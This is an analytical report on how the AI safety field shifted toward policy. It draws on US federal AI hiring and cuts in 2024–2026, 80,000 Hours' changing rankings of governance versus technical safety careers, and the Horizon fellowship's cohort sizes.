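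The new AI staff were easy to remove because many of the surge's recruits had been in their jobs for less than a year. Federal employees have weaker protection during a probationary period, which can last up to three years depending on the agency. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* makes this point about the cuts that began in February 2025 under the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the temporary body that Elon Musk led to reduce federal staff and spending. The cuts could fall heavily on the surge's recruits even without targeting AI.

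Former officials told Bennett (2025), in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, that most of these experts had left by April. Angelica Quirarte, who had helped to recruit about 250 AI experts, estimated that only a tenth remained, in remarks that The Independent repeated. In December Scott Kupor, Trump's OPM director, said that about 75 of some 200 were still in government. Quirarte had left her job unhappy with the new administration, and Kupor had reason to play down the losses. They may also have counted different people. Even by Kupor's count, more than three-fifths had left, though some would have gone without the cuts because a Presidential Innovation Fellowship lasts only a year.

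New AI jobs also became scarcer. Brookings found only 160 listings for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026, or about 10 a month, compared with 26 a month for all AI listings in 2024. By June 2026, the government as a whole had lost about 16,700 IT workers, net of new hires, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026).

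Officials still said they needed such people. The administration kept the chief AI officers whom agencies had appointed under Biden, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 urged agencies to adopt AI faster. One DOGE official complained that the government did not have enough tech talent. Demand therefore fell in early 2025 only in the sense that there were fewer posts and people.

### Recruitment in 2026

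The administration began to rebuild on 15 December 2025, when it launched the US Tech Force, a plan to hire 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Kupor hoped to hire the first group by the end of March, according to a Reuters report in Allwork.Space's *U.S. Government Moves to Hire 1,000 Engineers to Power AI Projects* (2025). Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025) reported that salaries would range from $135,000 to $195,000 and that recruits would go through the normal clearance process.

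Hiring was soon delayed again. OPM vetted candidates centrally so that many agencies could choose from one list, and by April it had sent out more than 700 names. But Kupor could not say whether anyone had started work, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. By May the programme had hired about 200 people, but only about 10 had started. About 60 were at work in June and about 500 by 17 November, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding, and another official said that the legal preference for veterans made hiring difficult. Both administrations recruited slowly, so slow recruitment does not by itself show that either lacked interest.

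OPM continued to press for talent in July, when Kupor told graduates of the US Digital Corps that "this government has starved for talent" (Robles, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*, 2026). The following month OPM told agencies to put technology recruitment at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that a third of external hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*, 2026).

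By late 2026 the Tech Force had placed about twice as many people as Biden's surge had in its first year, but this comparison makes it look better than it was. Its recruits include general software engineers, data scientists and product managers, and one of its first projects was a digital platform for children's savings accounts. Its 500 staff also equal only about 3 per cent of the net loss of IT workers recorded by June. The government mostly wanted people to build its software, so someone trained to advise on catastrophic risk from AI would rarely have been the obvious candidate.

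### When each measure rose and fell

| Date | Measure | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2021 | Authorised posts | Up | Yearly AI job listings rise from none to 184 |
| March 2021 | Stated need | Up | NSCAI's final report and the House hearing on it |
| May to autumn 2023 | Political attention | Sharply up | Senate hearings, Schumer's framework, AI Insight Forums |
| October to December 2023 | Stated need, authorised posts | Up | Executive Order 14110, then direct-hire authority |
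| October 2023 to March 2024 | Filled posts | Up | More than 172 hires |
| October 2024 | Filled posts | Up, more slowly | More than 250 hires since the order |
| Whole of 2024 | Authorised posts | Up | 318 AI job listings |
| January 2025 | Authorised posts | Down | Trump revokes the order behind the surge |
| February to April 2025 | Filled posts | Sharply down | Most of the surge's recruits leave |
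| July 2025 | Stated need, political attention | Still high | AI Action Plan, with the emphasis on adoption |
| January 2025 to April 2026 | Authorised posts | Down | 160 listings for full-time AI jobs |
| December 2025 | Stated need, authorised posts | Up | Tech Force launches with a goal of 1,000 hires |
| May to November 2026 | Filled posts | Up | Tech Force staff at work rise from about 10 to about 500 |

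## What did 80,000 Hours change in its career rankings, and why?

In August 2024 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy from second place to first in its career-path ranking, and technical safety research from first to second. The ranking had not moved steadily towards policy, which was also first in 2018 but lost that place around late 2021, the year Open Philanthropy announced its Technology Policy Fellowship. Of the nine reasons 80,000 Hours gave in 2024, more jobs and readier governments fit the demand explanation, faster AI progress fits the timelines explanation, and most of the others fit neither.

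### Two rankings

80,000 Hours has long kept one list that ranks the world's problems, with AI first, and another that ranks career paths, such as grantmaking or biosecurity research. Only the career list can show a preference between AI governance and technical safety research. 80,000 Hours described the order of the paths as its rough view of their expected impact for a reader equally suited to all of them. It warned that the best jobs on a lower-ranked path will often do more good than most jobs on a higher-ranked one.

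Arden Koehler, the organisation's website director, explained how it drew up the lists in a reply to a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum. Staff and outside advisers gave their personal rankings in surveys, which 80,000 Hours does not publish. Koehler started from the previous list and combined their answers by judgement, without a formula or a vote. Paths that few readers could follow ranked lower or were left out. Earlier versions of the site gave numerical scores to the world problems, but the team stopped because its views did not really depend on them.

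A list made this way records what a group of informed people thought, but not how strongly. Governance could have overtaken technical research in 2024 because 80,000 Hours had come to value it far more, or because the two had been nearly level and a small change in opinion reversed their order.

### Policy first, then second

80,000 Hours was promoting AI policy careers years before the policy turn. In June 2017 it published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* by Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Brundage called policy "just as important" as technical research and said it had become relatively more neglected. He estimated that less than a tenth of AI policy work dealt with the highly capable systems that might come later, while a larger and faster-growing share dealt with matters such as driverless cars and drones.

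Brundage thought the work was urgent because solutions could take a long time to implement, some questions were easier to settle before people's interests became fixed, and nobody could rule out a sudden advance. His argument depended on uncertainty about when advanced AI would arrive, not on expecting it soon, so it would have held even if forecasts had never shortened. He advised people with research experience to work on the open questions, and thought advocacy could wait because there were still few good proposals to advocate.

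The guide did not rank careers, but 80,000 Hours published a numbered list of ten "priority paths" in 2018, with AI policy and strategy first and technical safety research second. It described them as paths it was especially excited about and did not say that the numbers were ranks. In later announcements it treated the order as meaningful, so it probably put policy first deliberately.

The following January, 80,000 Hours published a longer argument for policy work, *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*. Its staff had spoken to three senior US officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers and several outside advisers and researchers. They concluded that the government would probably be a key actor in the development of advanced AI and that there was room for hundreds of people to build relevant expertise. 80,000 Hours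 also hired Niel Bowerman as its in-house specialist on AI policy careers, two years before the policy turn began. Paying his salary cost more than adding a career to a list, so the hire showed a stronger commitment.

Policy then lost first place to technical safety research, which 80,000 Hours ranked "ahead of AI policy" in *Which career paths are highest-impact?*, a social media thread from about late 2021. 80,000 Hours said it made the change because demand for technical safety engineers seemed to have risen significantly over the previous few years. It called the ranking "sketchy" and told readers that their own fit would usually matter more. But on 9 November 2021, in *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, Todd (2021) still told readers that the policy path might be their best way to have a social impact if they were well suited to it.

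80,000 Hours made several other changes in its 2021 list in response to increased funding for its top problems. It explained that the main shortage was now of founders for new projects. It added a path for founders and brought back operations management, because new organisations needed people to run them. It also demoted earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate.

In the 2021 swap, 80,000 Hours, the field's best-known careers adviser, put technical work first while Open Philanthropy was setting up a policy fellowship and governance grants were about to nearly triple. This suggests that the whole field did not turn towards policy together. 80,000 Hours attributed the swap to a change in the job market, and it gave a similar reason for the opposite move in 2024.

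### The guides and list of 2023

80,000 Hours rewrote its career advice on both AI governance and technical safety research shortly after ChatGPT's release. It lists new reviews of both paths in June 2023, so the rewriting does not itself show a preference for policy. A condensed version of the governance review, *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, connected the growing interest in regulation with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and suggested that more prominent discussion of catastrophic risk might create openings for policy.

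In July 2023 the organisation also revised its 2019 article *Working in US AI policy*. The new version described AI governance as "one of our few top-recommended priority paths" but did not give it a numerical rank. A section on the government's shortage of AI skills reported that senior staff in governments and AI companies had told 80,000 Hours they struggled to find qualified people, and that speakers at every national security and technology conference it attended had complained about the government's lack of expertise. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that much of this demand was probably for machine-learning engineers and other technical specialists.

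The article also explained why hundreds of people should prepare for such careers. 80,000 Hours thought that at least 20 senior offices would be involved in decisions about advanced AI and that each should have someone who understood the issues. If a typical entrant has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching a senior post, about 200 people need to start. This is an estimate of how many experts the government should have, whether or not officials wanted them, so it is weak evidence of government demand, even though it appears alongside reports of a skills shortage.

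The article generally advised readers to take a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior government job in Washington, because the companies mattered more to AI development in the near term and had fewer people in senior roles. It also warned that the median person in US AI policy would probably have little social impact, and it based its case for the career on the small chance of being in the right office at a decisive moment.

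The evidence for the December 2023 list is less direct. Manifold's *Which of these career paths will 80,000 Hours list as the highest-impact* (2024), a question on a prediction-market site, names 11 priority paths that had been on the list since that month, including governance and technical safety research. Governance appears first on Manifold, but it also has the highest odds, so its position may not reflect 80,000 Hours' own order. The August 2024 announcement is a better guide because it states that governance "swapped places" with technical research, which became second. Technical research must therefore have been first and governance second until then.

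| Date | Publication | AI policy or governance | Technical safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Policy guide | Not ranked | Not ranked |
| 2018 | Ten priority paths | First | Second |
| January 2019 | Case for US AI policy | Not ranked | Not ranked |
| About late 2021 | Updated top ten | Below technical research | First |
| July 2023 | Revised US policy article | A top path, no number | Not ranked |
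| December 2023 | Eleven priority paths | Listed, probably second | Listed, probably first |
| August 2024 | Announcement of the swap | First | Second |
| September 2025 | Career reviews page | First | Second |
| June 2026 | Top career paths page | No stated ranking | No stated ranking |

80,000 Hours renamed its policy path several times over these years, from "AI policy and strategy" to "AI governance and coordination" and then "AI governance and policy". The work it covered may have changed too, so its first-place rankings in 2018 and 2024 are not exactly comparable.

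### The nine reasons of August 2024

80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* gives nine reasons for the swap, without indicating how much each one counted. The table sorts them in two ways. The strict version counts a reason only if it directly mentions faster AI progress, government readiness or philanthropic resources. The generous version adds reasons that would make most sense if one of those three explanations were true.

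| Stated reason | Strict sorting | Generous sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experts are more excited about using technical skills to shape policy | None | Demand |
| 2. Many technically skilled people are choosing governance | None | Supply |
| 3. Governance jobs inside AI companies can be critical | None | None |
| 4. There are many more governance roles, and governments are readier to act | Demand | Demand |
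| 5. Governance is a less developed field than technical research | None | None |
| 6. Industry is resisting policies that would reduce risk | None | Demand |
| 7. Governance is needed against misuse and other risks besides misalignment | None | None |
| 8. Faster progress and fiercer competition may require decisions that buy time | Timelines | Timelines |
| 9. Technical solutions will need rules to ensure that developers use them | None | Demand |

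In the strict version, one reason supports the demand explanation, one supports timelines and seven support none of the explanations. In the generous version, four support demand and one supports timelines, but the extra demand reasons are all debatable. Reason 6 counts only because industry would be unlikely to resist policies that no government was considering, and reason 9 only because 80,000 Hours thought it increasingly plausible that such rules were feasible. Reason 1 could just as fairly count towards timelines, because tests for dangerous abilities matter more as models become more capable. The count depends too much on how the reasons are sorted to settle which explanation is right.

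Even the two clearest reasons are ambiguous. Reason 4 combines an increase in jobs with a change in governments, but the jobs need not be government jobs. If philanthropists were paying for many of them, that half of the reason would count as funder supply. Reason 8 includes accelerating progress, but there is no date or statement that anyone at 80,000 Hours had changed a forecast. It also depends partly on competition between developers, which could intensify even if timelines stayed the same.

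Two of the reasons were also too old to explain a change in 2024. Brundage had described policy as the more neglected field in 2017, but 80,000 Hours still ranked technical research first in 2021. Reason 5 can therefore help explain why governance ranked highly, but not why it rose. Much the same is true of reason 7, since the 2017 guide already listed autonomous weapons and geopolitical instability among the problems for AI policy. 80,000 Hours presented the other seven reasons as recent developments, with phrases such as "increasingly excited" and "it's become more clear".

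The readiness of governments is the easiest of those developments to check against public events. In the same announcement, 80,000 Hours said that when it first recommended AI governance careers, very few roles dealt with the most important problems and most of the work was research into nascent ideas. Since then, it wrote, there had been international summits, export controls on AI hardware, President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act. In the week of the announcement, California's legislature passed SB-1047, a contested AI regulation bill. These events make demand the best supported of the three explanations for the swap, but they involve several governments, and most are laws or agreements rather than requests for staff.

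The overlap between the two fields matters here too, because Reason 1 concerns people who use technical knowledge to design rules on computing power or tests of dangerous models. If 80,000 Hours had counted that work as technical research, the experts' enthusiasm for it would have been a reason to keep ranking technical research first.

### How far the reasons can be trusted

The published reasons may not be the ones that changed the ranking. Koehler wrote that 80,000 Hours usually adjusted its rankings without first redoing the articles behind them, often in response to surveys, feedback or events. The organisation could have moved governance up because its advisers had done so in the surveys, and only then written down the arguments for it. It updated its governance career review in the same month, so it did at least revisit the research. But only the unpublished surveys could show which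 arguments had persuaded people.

80,000 Hours seems to have followed the job market in both 2021 and 2024. In 2021 it said that demand for safety engineers had risen, and put technical research first. In 2024 it put governance first, partly because the number of governance roles had risen particularly fast, though this was only one of its nine reasons. The 2021 swap is some evidence against the suspicion that 80,000 Hours wanted to promote policy and looked for reasons afterwards.

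Its funding raises a different doubt, because a footnote to the 2024 announcement discloses that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The footnote is attached to a link to an Open Philanthropy post about the kinds of people it would like to see in AI governance. This does not establish that Open Philanthropy influenced the ranking. Policy fell behind in 2021, the year Open Philanthropy began recruiting for its own policy fellowship, which would be odd if the funder had simply imposed a preference for policy.

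A funder could also affect the ranking without asking for anything. Open Philanthropy funded organisations that hire people to work on AI governance, and 80,000 Hours counted the growth in such jobs as a reason to recommend the field. Grants could have pushed governance up the list even if everyone at 80,000 Hours judged the evidence independently. The 2021 thread shows that 80,000 Hours was willing to say when growth in funding had changed its advice. It did not mention funding among its nine reasons in 2024, perhaps because it saw the new jobs but not the grants behind them.

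80,000 Hours may also have been following the people it advises. Reason 1 is the enthusiasm of experts, and Reason 2 is that 80,000 Hours knew of many technically skilled people who were choosing governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there. Both describe a shift other people had already made, and either could be a result of the policy turn. If, for example, the fellowships had drawn technical people to Washington and those people's choices had helped persuade 80,000 Hours, the ranking would repeat evidence the fellowships had already provided.

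The surveys probably increase this overlap. A forum user pointed out to Koehler that the six advisers named on the organisation's website all had close ties to effective altruism. Koehler replied that the organisation consulted many others and that its main difficulty was finding credible experts with time to help, but added that people who shared its values tended to be more excited to work with it. The ranking is therefore best read as a summary of opinion inside the field in 2024, and it can't independently confirm why that opinion had changed.

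### The 2025 decision to focus on advanced AI

Timelines played a much larger part in the organisation's next major decision. On 20 March 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced that 80,000 Hours would direct its proactive effort towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The organisation had defined AGI as a highly autonomous system able to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Niel Bowerman, whom it had hired in 2019 to advise on AI policy careers, wrote that it was plausible that leading AI companies would develop AGI by 2030.

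In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), published on its website, 80,000 Hours put timing first when explaining the decision. It said that AGI might arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was still a chance to influence the outcome before laws and norms became fixed. In 2024, it had mentioned accelerating progress only eighth in its list and had given no date. Because 80,000 Hours was willing to say when shorter timelines were the main reason for a decision, they are less likely to have been the main unstated reason for the swap, though its staff may well have shortened their forecasts before August 2024.

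80,000 Hours also faced a different choice in 2025. It put AI ahead of other problems and planned little or no new research on careers in unrelated areas, but it did not say that policy should grow at the expense of technical research. Shorter timelines led it to put more of its own effort into AI as a whole, which could enlarge both fields without changing policy's share. Its point about laws and norms does favour starting policy work early, but Brundage had made the same argument in his guide eight years earlier, when he had no firm date in mind.

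80,000 Hours later softened its forecast but kept its focus on AI. Some time after January 2026, it replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade" and explained that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. In May, 80,000 Hours (2026) was still concentrating on advanced AI, which it considered "likely by 2040" and potentially much sooner. According to a footnote, it chose conservative wording to keep the document from going out of date, so the 2040 date does not mean its forecast had slipped again.

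In September 2025, 80,000 Hours still ranked governance first and technical research second, even though the US government had lost AI staff early that year. The unchanged order is only weak evidence against the demand explanation. Governance should have become less attractive if the ranking depended mainly on the number of federal AI posts, but the path also includes jobs in companies, nonprofits and other governments. Koehler also starts from the previous list, which would slow any change.

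### The 2026 list

By June 2026 80,000 Hours had replaced the ranking with something looser. 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* presents 24 paths as the highest-impact careers it knows of, but does not say that it has ranked them. Six come first and carry the label "key bottleneck":

- AI safety fieldbuilding
- grantmaking
- pandemic prevention and biosecurity
- US electoral politics
- scaling organisations
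- technical governance

Most of the rest are listed alphabetically. Technical safety research is in this group, without the label, and appears near the top only because of the first letter of its name. A site menu from November 2026 lists AI governance and policy first among AI careers and technical research second, the same order as in 80,000 Hours' earlier ranking, but the menu is not presented as a ranking by impact.

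The label does imply some priority, and it now applies to different work than before. In September 2025, grantmaking was seventh of 11 ranked paths, and building the effective altruism community, the nearest equivalent to fieldbuilding, was eighth. AI safety fieldbuilding means recruiting, training and connecting the people who do research, policy and communications. 80,000 Hours published a career review of it on 9 April 2026. The summary in *Narrations*, its audio article series, suggests that fieldbuilding "may actually have more impact" than the research and policy most people think of.

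Grantmakers and fieldbuilders turn philanthropic money into projects and trained candidates, so a shortage of them is a supply-side shortage. The label is therefore consistent with what Open Philanthropy's staff said in 2023 about their own lack of grantmakers. But it describes conditions in 2026, and 80,000 Hours had not made the same diagnosis when it ranked governance first in 2024.

Policy still does well on the new list, but 80,000 Hours has divided the single governance path into several, including technical governance, policy research, jobs in the US government, congressional staffing and advocacy. Technical governance has the bottleneck label, and so does electoral politics, which was not a separate path on earlier lists. Jobs in the US government and on congressional staffs do not have the label, although these were the careers 80,000 Hours argued for in 2019.

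## How do US policy fellowships work, and how fast did they grow?

The US policy fellowship with the closest ties to AI safety placed 15 fellows in 2022, its first year, and chose 35 for 2026, growth of about 24 per cent a year. The programme trains people part-time, helps them find a host office and then pays their salaries.

Fellowship counts are better evidence than the rankings of 80,000 Hours that effort moved to policy, because they count people who left a job or a degree to work on it, while the rankings show what a group of advisers thought. But the number of places depends heavily on how many fellows the programme's staff can handle.

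### From application to permanent job

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, runs the Horizon Fellowship. Applications for the 2027 cohort closed on 30 August 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and complete a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November. Each applicant picks one track: the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. Horizon does not ask for policy experience, but it looks for knowledge of a technology such as AI or biotechnology, gained through a job, research, coursework or independent study.

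Training is part-time and remote from January to March, so people can keep their jobs or finish their degrees. They learn how the federal government works, practise writing memos and analysing policy, and then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in the field. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, which describes the 2023 round, lists a workload of seven to ten hours a week for ten weeks. In that round, people going to Congress instead did three weeks of paid, full-time training in Washington under a partner organisation.

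Matching follows in April and May. Candidates choose which host offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and coaches them for interviews. Hosts can turn them down. In the 2023 round, anyone on the think tank or executive branch track who had not found a host within two months of training had to leave the programme. Few people seem to fail at this stage. All 15 finalists in the first round found hosts. Horizon reports that most fellows now get more than one offer, though hosts do not have to pay the fellows they accept.

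Placements usually begin in the summer. The host directs the fellow's work while Horizon pays, for six months for junior fellows and 12 months for everyone else. Fellows can serve a second term somewhere else. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that a fellow can spend one year at a think tank and the next in Congress or the executive branch, or the other way round. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* reports that O'Neil, a biosecurity graduate, planned to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then move to the executive branch. Because of second terms, the number of fellows at work in a given month can be well above the size of the latest cohort.

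Horizon intends the fellowship to lead to a permanent job in policy, and it says more than 90 per cent of its alumni have found one. Zwetsloot told the *Chronicle* that this aim affected pay. He said too low a salary would shut people out, but too high a one would attract people who would never accept government pay afterwards. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and junior fellows $70,000. For the 2027 cohort the figures are $130,000 and $78,000, with at least $190,000 for a new grade of senior fellow. Horizon's salary bill has therefore probably grown faster than its number of fellows.

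### The older programmes behind the model

Earlier programs already used this arrangement. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed scientists in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress placed engineers and computer scientists in Congress. In 2021 Open Philanthropy named both as models for its fellowship and told applicants to expect a very similar experience. One member of its first cohort, Joseph Keller, had already been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation.

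The older programmes can place fellows faster. TechCongress' *Applications are open for the 2021 Congressional Innovation Scholars Program* gives a deadline of 5 February 2021 for placements starting in mid-June, a little over four months later. Horizon's fellows wait most of a year, largely because they train part-time before they begin looking for a host. The number of TechCongress fellows would therefore change sooner after an event such as the release of ChatGPT than the number of Horizon fellows would.

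Open Philanthropy's fellowship differed from the programmes it was modelled on by offering think tank placements and by seeking people who shared its interest in the long-term effects of a few technologies, especially AI and biotechnology. Because it selected for that interest, the fellowship can serve as a measure of AI safety effort. TechCongress recruits technologists of every kind, and they work on whatever their offices handle. *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* includes a fellow who works for Representative Jan Schakowsky on consumer privacy, data security, autonomous vehicles, digital trade and AI in healthcare. None of these topics concerns catastrophic risk. Someone counting "AI fellows" at TechCongress could reasonably include or exclude him, so annual totals would mean little without a rule for such cases.

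### Open Philanthropy's first round

Open Philanthropy announced the Technology Policy Fellowship in the summer of 2021 to increase the number of people working on US policy related to its "longtermist" grants, which were meant to protect humanity's long-term future. It hoped that some fellows would stay in government or at other Washington organisations, while others might find that policy did not suit them and take what they had learned to a technology company or nonprofit. It expected much of the benefit to come from careers that included some time in the US government. Many of the most influential government posts require citizenship, so it focused on people who were citizens or could plausibly become citizens.

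These aims did not depend on advanced AI arriving soon. The programme took recent graduates and mid-career people, and a graduate who began as a think tank assistant in 2022 would need many years to reach a senior post. The design fits the long timelines in Cotra's 2020 report, but an organisation unsure about timing might also start training people early.

Zwetsloot traces the idea to a hiring problem. In 2019 he was helping to recruit staff for the new Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he met people who knew the technology very well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical people he met but knew of few programmes to send them to. By his account, the need for a fellowship arose two years before it launched,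 and before Cotra had shortened her forecast. But the employer was a think tank that Open Philanthropy had paid to create, so this was not yet demand from government.

Applicants had to write a short essay proposing one policy on AI, biosecurity or a related technology, and a statement of how their plans fit Open Philanthropy's goals. The standard for technical expertise was loose. Open Philanthropy told applicants that "technology expertise" meant less in Washington than in San Francisco, and that someone from health technology could usually present their experience as relevant. It gave more weight to communication and temperament, which it thought were harder to teach than how Congress works.

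Ten of the 15 fellows in the first cohort, placed in 2022, specialised in AI and five in biosecurity, according to Open Philanthropy's published biographies. Ten of the 15 began outside government, at think tanks, while three went to federal agencies and two to Congress. Among the AI fellows, seven were at think tanks, one was at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one worked for Senator Martin Heinrich and one for a Senate subcommittee on space and science. An "AI fellow" was not necessarily working on catastrophic risk, even though the cohort was chosen partly for its interest in Open Philanthropy's priorities. Michael Yang, for example, who had worked on algorithmic fairness, joined a project on equity in public-sector technology.

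In August 2021, before the first deadline, someone asked Open Philanthropy whether it would run the fellowship again. It replied that it expected to want more such programmes but was unsure whether it could find enough suitable applicants, or enough staff and contractors to run them. It thought a staff shortage would be the most likely reason not to repeat the fellowship. Extra administrators would not have solved the problem, because the work needed people who knew both Washington policy and Open Philanthropy's priorities. Open Philanthropy gave this answer before the boom in AI policy, so it could not have been an attempt to explain the boom away.

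### The handover to Horizon

Zwetsloot led the project from the start, but he had no legal organisation to house it and had never run a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate it as a trial. Horizon became a separate organisation in 2022. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" Horizon (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*). An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that Horizon's founders had initially worked as its consultants until they could set up their own legal entity, and that Open Philanthropy had taken no active role in screening, training or placing fellows.

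The fellowship changed its name partway through the second round. Open Philanthropy advertised the 2023 fellowship on its own website, and the following summer Horizon announced that "our 2023 fellows" were starting work, in a post that the Daily Caller News Foundation quotes. Both almost certainly refer to the same cohort. Counting from Horizon's founding would leave out the first cohort, and treating the two names as separate programmes could count the second cohort twice.

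The selection criteria also seem to have changed. In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked for "sufficient alignment" with its longtermist interests. In a document last updated in August 2022, it still said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it expected no particular worldview. By October 2023 Politico could no longer find that language on Horizon's page about the fellowship, and both Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not screen applicants for beliefs about long-term AI risk. If later cohorts drew more people from outside the AI safety field, then the rise in fellows overstates how much of the field's own effort moved into policy. But people who worry about AI may keep applying in large numbers even if no one selects for them.

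### How many fellows each year

Horizon reported 27 fellows in its 2025 cohort, which it called its largest yet, and 35 in its latest cohort, for 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an entry on a reference site that checks its claims against their sources, confirms the 2025 figure. The 2026 figure comes from a job advertisement, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), which also says that more than 80 fellows had received placements since 2022.

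Horizon's total of just above 80 fellows, minus 15 for 2022 and 27 for 2025, leaves about 40 for 2023 and 2024 together, or roughly 20 a year. This assumes that the total includes the 2022 class, which Open Philanthropy had paid for. It almost certainly does, because otherwise the 2023 and 2024 cohorts would need at least 54 members between them, and each was smaller than 27, so together they had at most 52. With about 40 fellows between them and no more than 26 in either, each cohort had at least about 13.

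| Cohort | Applications closed | Before or after ChatGPT | Placements start | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15 September 2021 | Before | Summer 2022 | 15 |
| 2023 | 2022, probably by early autumn | Almost certainly before | February to summer 2023 | About 20 (estimate) |
| 2024 | Probably late summer 2023 | After | Probably summer 2024 | About 20 (estimate) |
| 2025 | 30 August 2024 | After | By August 2025 | 27 |
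| 2026 | 28 August 2025 | After | Summer 2026 | 35 |
| 2027 | 30 August 2026 | After | Summer 2027 | Most offers due by the end of November 2026 |

The yearly intake of the best-known policy fellowship grew by 80 per cent between 2022 and 2025. In the LessWrong estimate of the field's workforce, the number of technical safety staff doubled over the same years and the number of other staff grew fivefold. The fellowship's intake grew slightly more slowly than technical research, so its growth alone is not evidence that policy's share of the field rose.

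By January 2026 Horizon had placed more than five times as many people in total as in its first year. A new programme's cumulative total rises quickly even when its annual intake stays the same, and at a constant 15 people a year Horizon's would still have quadrupled between 2022 and 2025. Horizon says that a large majority of its alumni stay in policy and public service. The fellowship added to the policy workforce mainly by placing people every year, and only secondarily by getting bigger. Open Philanthropy's decision to launch it in 2021 therefore matters more to the origins of the policy turn than any later increase in its size.

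### What each cohort could have been reacting to

The 2023 fellows almost certainly applied before ChatGPT's release and found their hosts after it. Most offers had probably gone out before the release, since training began in January 2023 and the programme takes about three months to choose among applicants. ChatGPT could therefore have affected where these fellows went, but it could hardly have affected how many the programme selected.

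The 2024 fellowship cohort had fewer than 27 members and perhaps only about 20. This estimate is too rough to rule out a rise, since cohorts of 15 in 2023 and 25 in 2024 would fit the same totals. But it does rule out the kind of surge one might have expected after ChatGPT, the extinction statement and the Senate hearings in 2023.

*Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a notice on LessWrong, set a deadline of 30 August 2024 for the 2025 cohort and required applicants to be able to start work in Washington by August 2025. They applied before Trump's election, while Biden's talent surge was still hiring, and most of them began work after Trump's administration had cut federal AI staff. Dating this cohort by its placements would therefore make fellowships appear to grow as government posts disappeared, although the fellows had decided to apply the year before. 80,000 Hours moved governance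 to first place in its ranking in the same month as the deadline, so the new ranking can have prompted few of the applications.

The 2026 cohort is a better test of how the fellowship responded to the cuts. Rise's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on a careers site, gives the deadline as 28 August 2025. By then, applicants knew that Trump had revoked Biden's order and that most of the surge's recruits had left. Horizon still chose its largest cohort so far. This fits poorly with a version of the demand explanation that relies on counts of federal AI jobs. It fits better with a broader version, since the White House had just urged agencies to adopt AI faster and fellows could also go to Congress or a think tank.

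Dating cohorts by application round shows when people chose to apply, but the number accepted depends on Horizon. In its January 2026 advertisement, Horizon called staff capacity "the biggest bottleneck" to further expansion. It had reason to say this because it was trying to hire, but Open Philanthropy had given almost the same answer in August 2021, before ChatGPT was released and about a programme that did not yet have any fellows. This agreement supports the funder supply explanation, at least for the size of each cohort. However, staff capacity could be the main limit only if there were already enough good candidates and willing hosts.

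### Biosecurity fellows as a comparison

Comparing AI fellows with biosecurity fellows helps separate the effect of AI forecasts from other causes of growth, because both groups had the same training, matching process and funder. AI places should have grown faster than biosecurity places if people or funders were reacting mainly to shorter AI timelines, and at about the same rate if the programme was growing because it had more money and staff.

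The 2022 cohort had twice as many AI fellows as biosecurity fellows. Descriptions of later cohorts are too vague to continue the comparison. In November 2023 The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote that most of the Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellows had backgrounds in AI and biotechnology, with one working on space, and in 2026 Horizon described its placements as primarily in AI and biotechnology. If biosecurity had kept its one-third share, it would account for about 12 of the 35 fellows chosen for 2026. A much smaller number would suggest that something specific to AI was driving the growth.

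The makeup of the first cohort still helps to explain the launch. Open Philanthropy created and announced the AI and biosecurity places together, on the same terms. A third of the cohort worked on biosecurity, which changing expectations about AI cannot easily explain. A general wish to put people who shared its priorities into government can explain both groups. So could demand for different kinds of expertise, since officials clearly needed biosecurity staff after Covid-19 emerged. One of the 2022 fellows helped to run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free home tests and masks.

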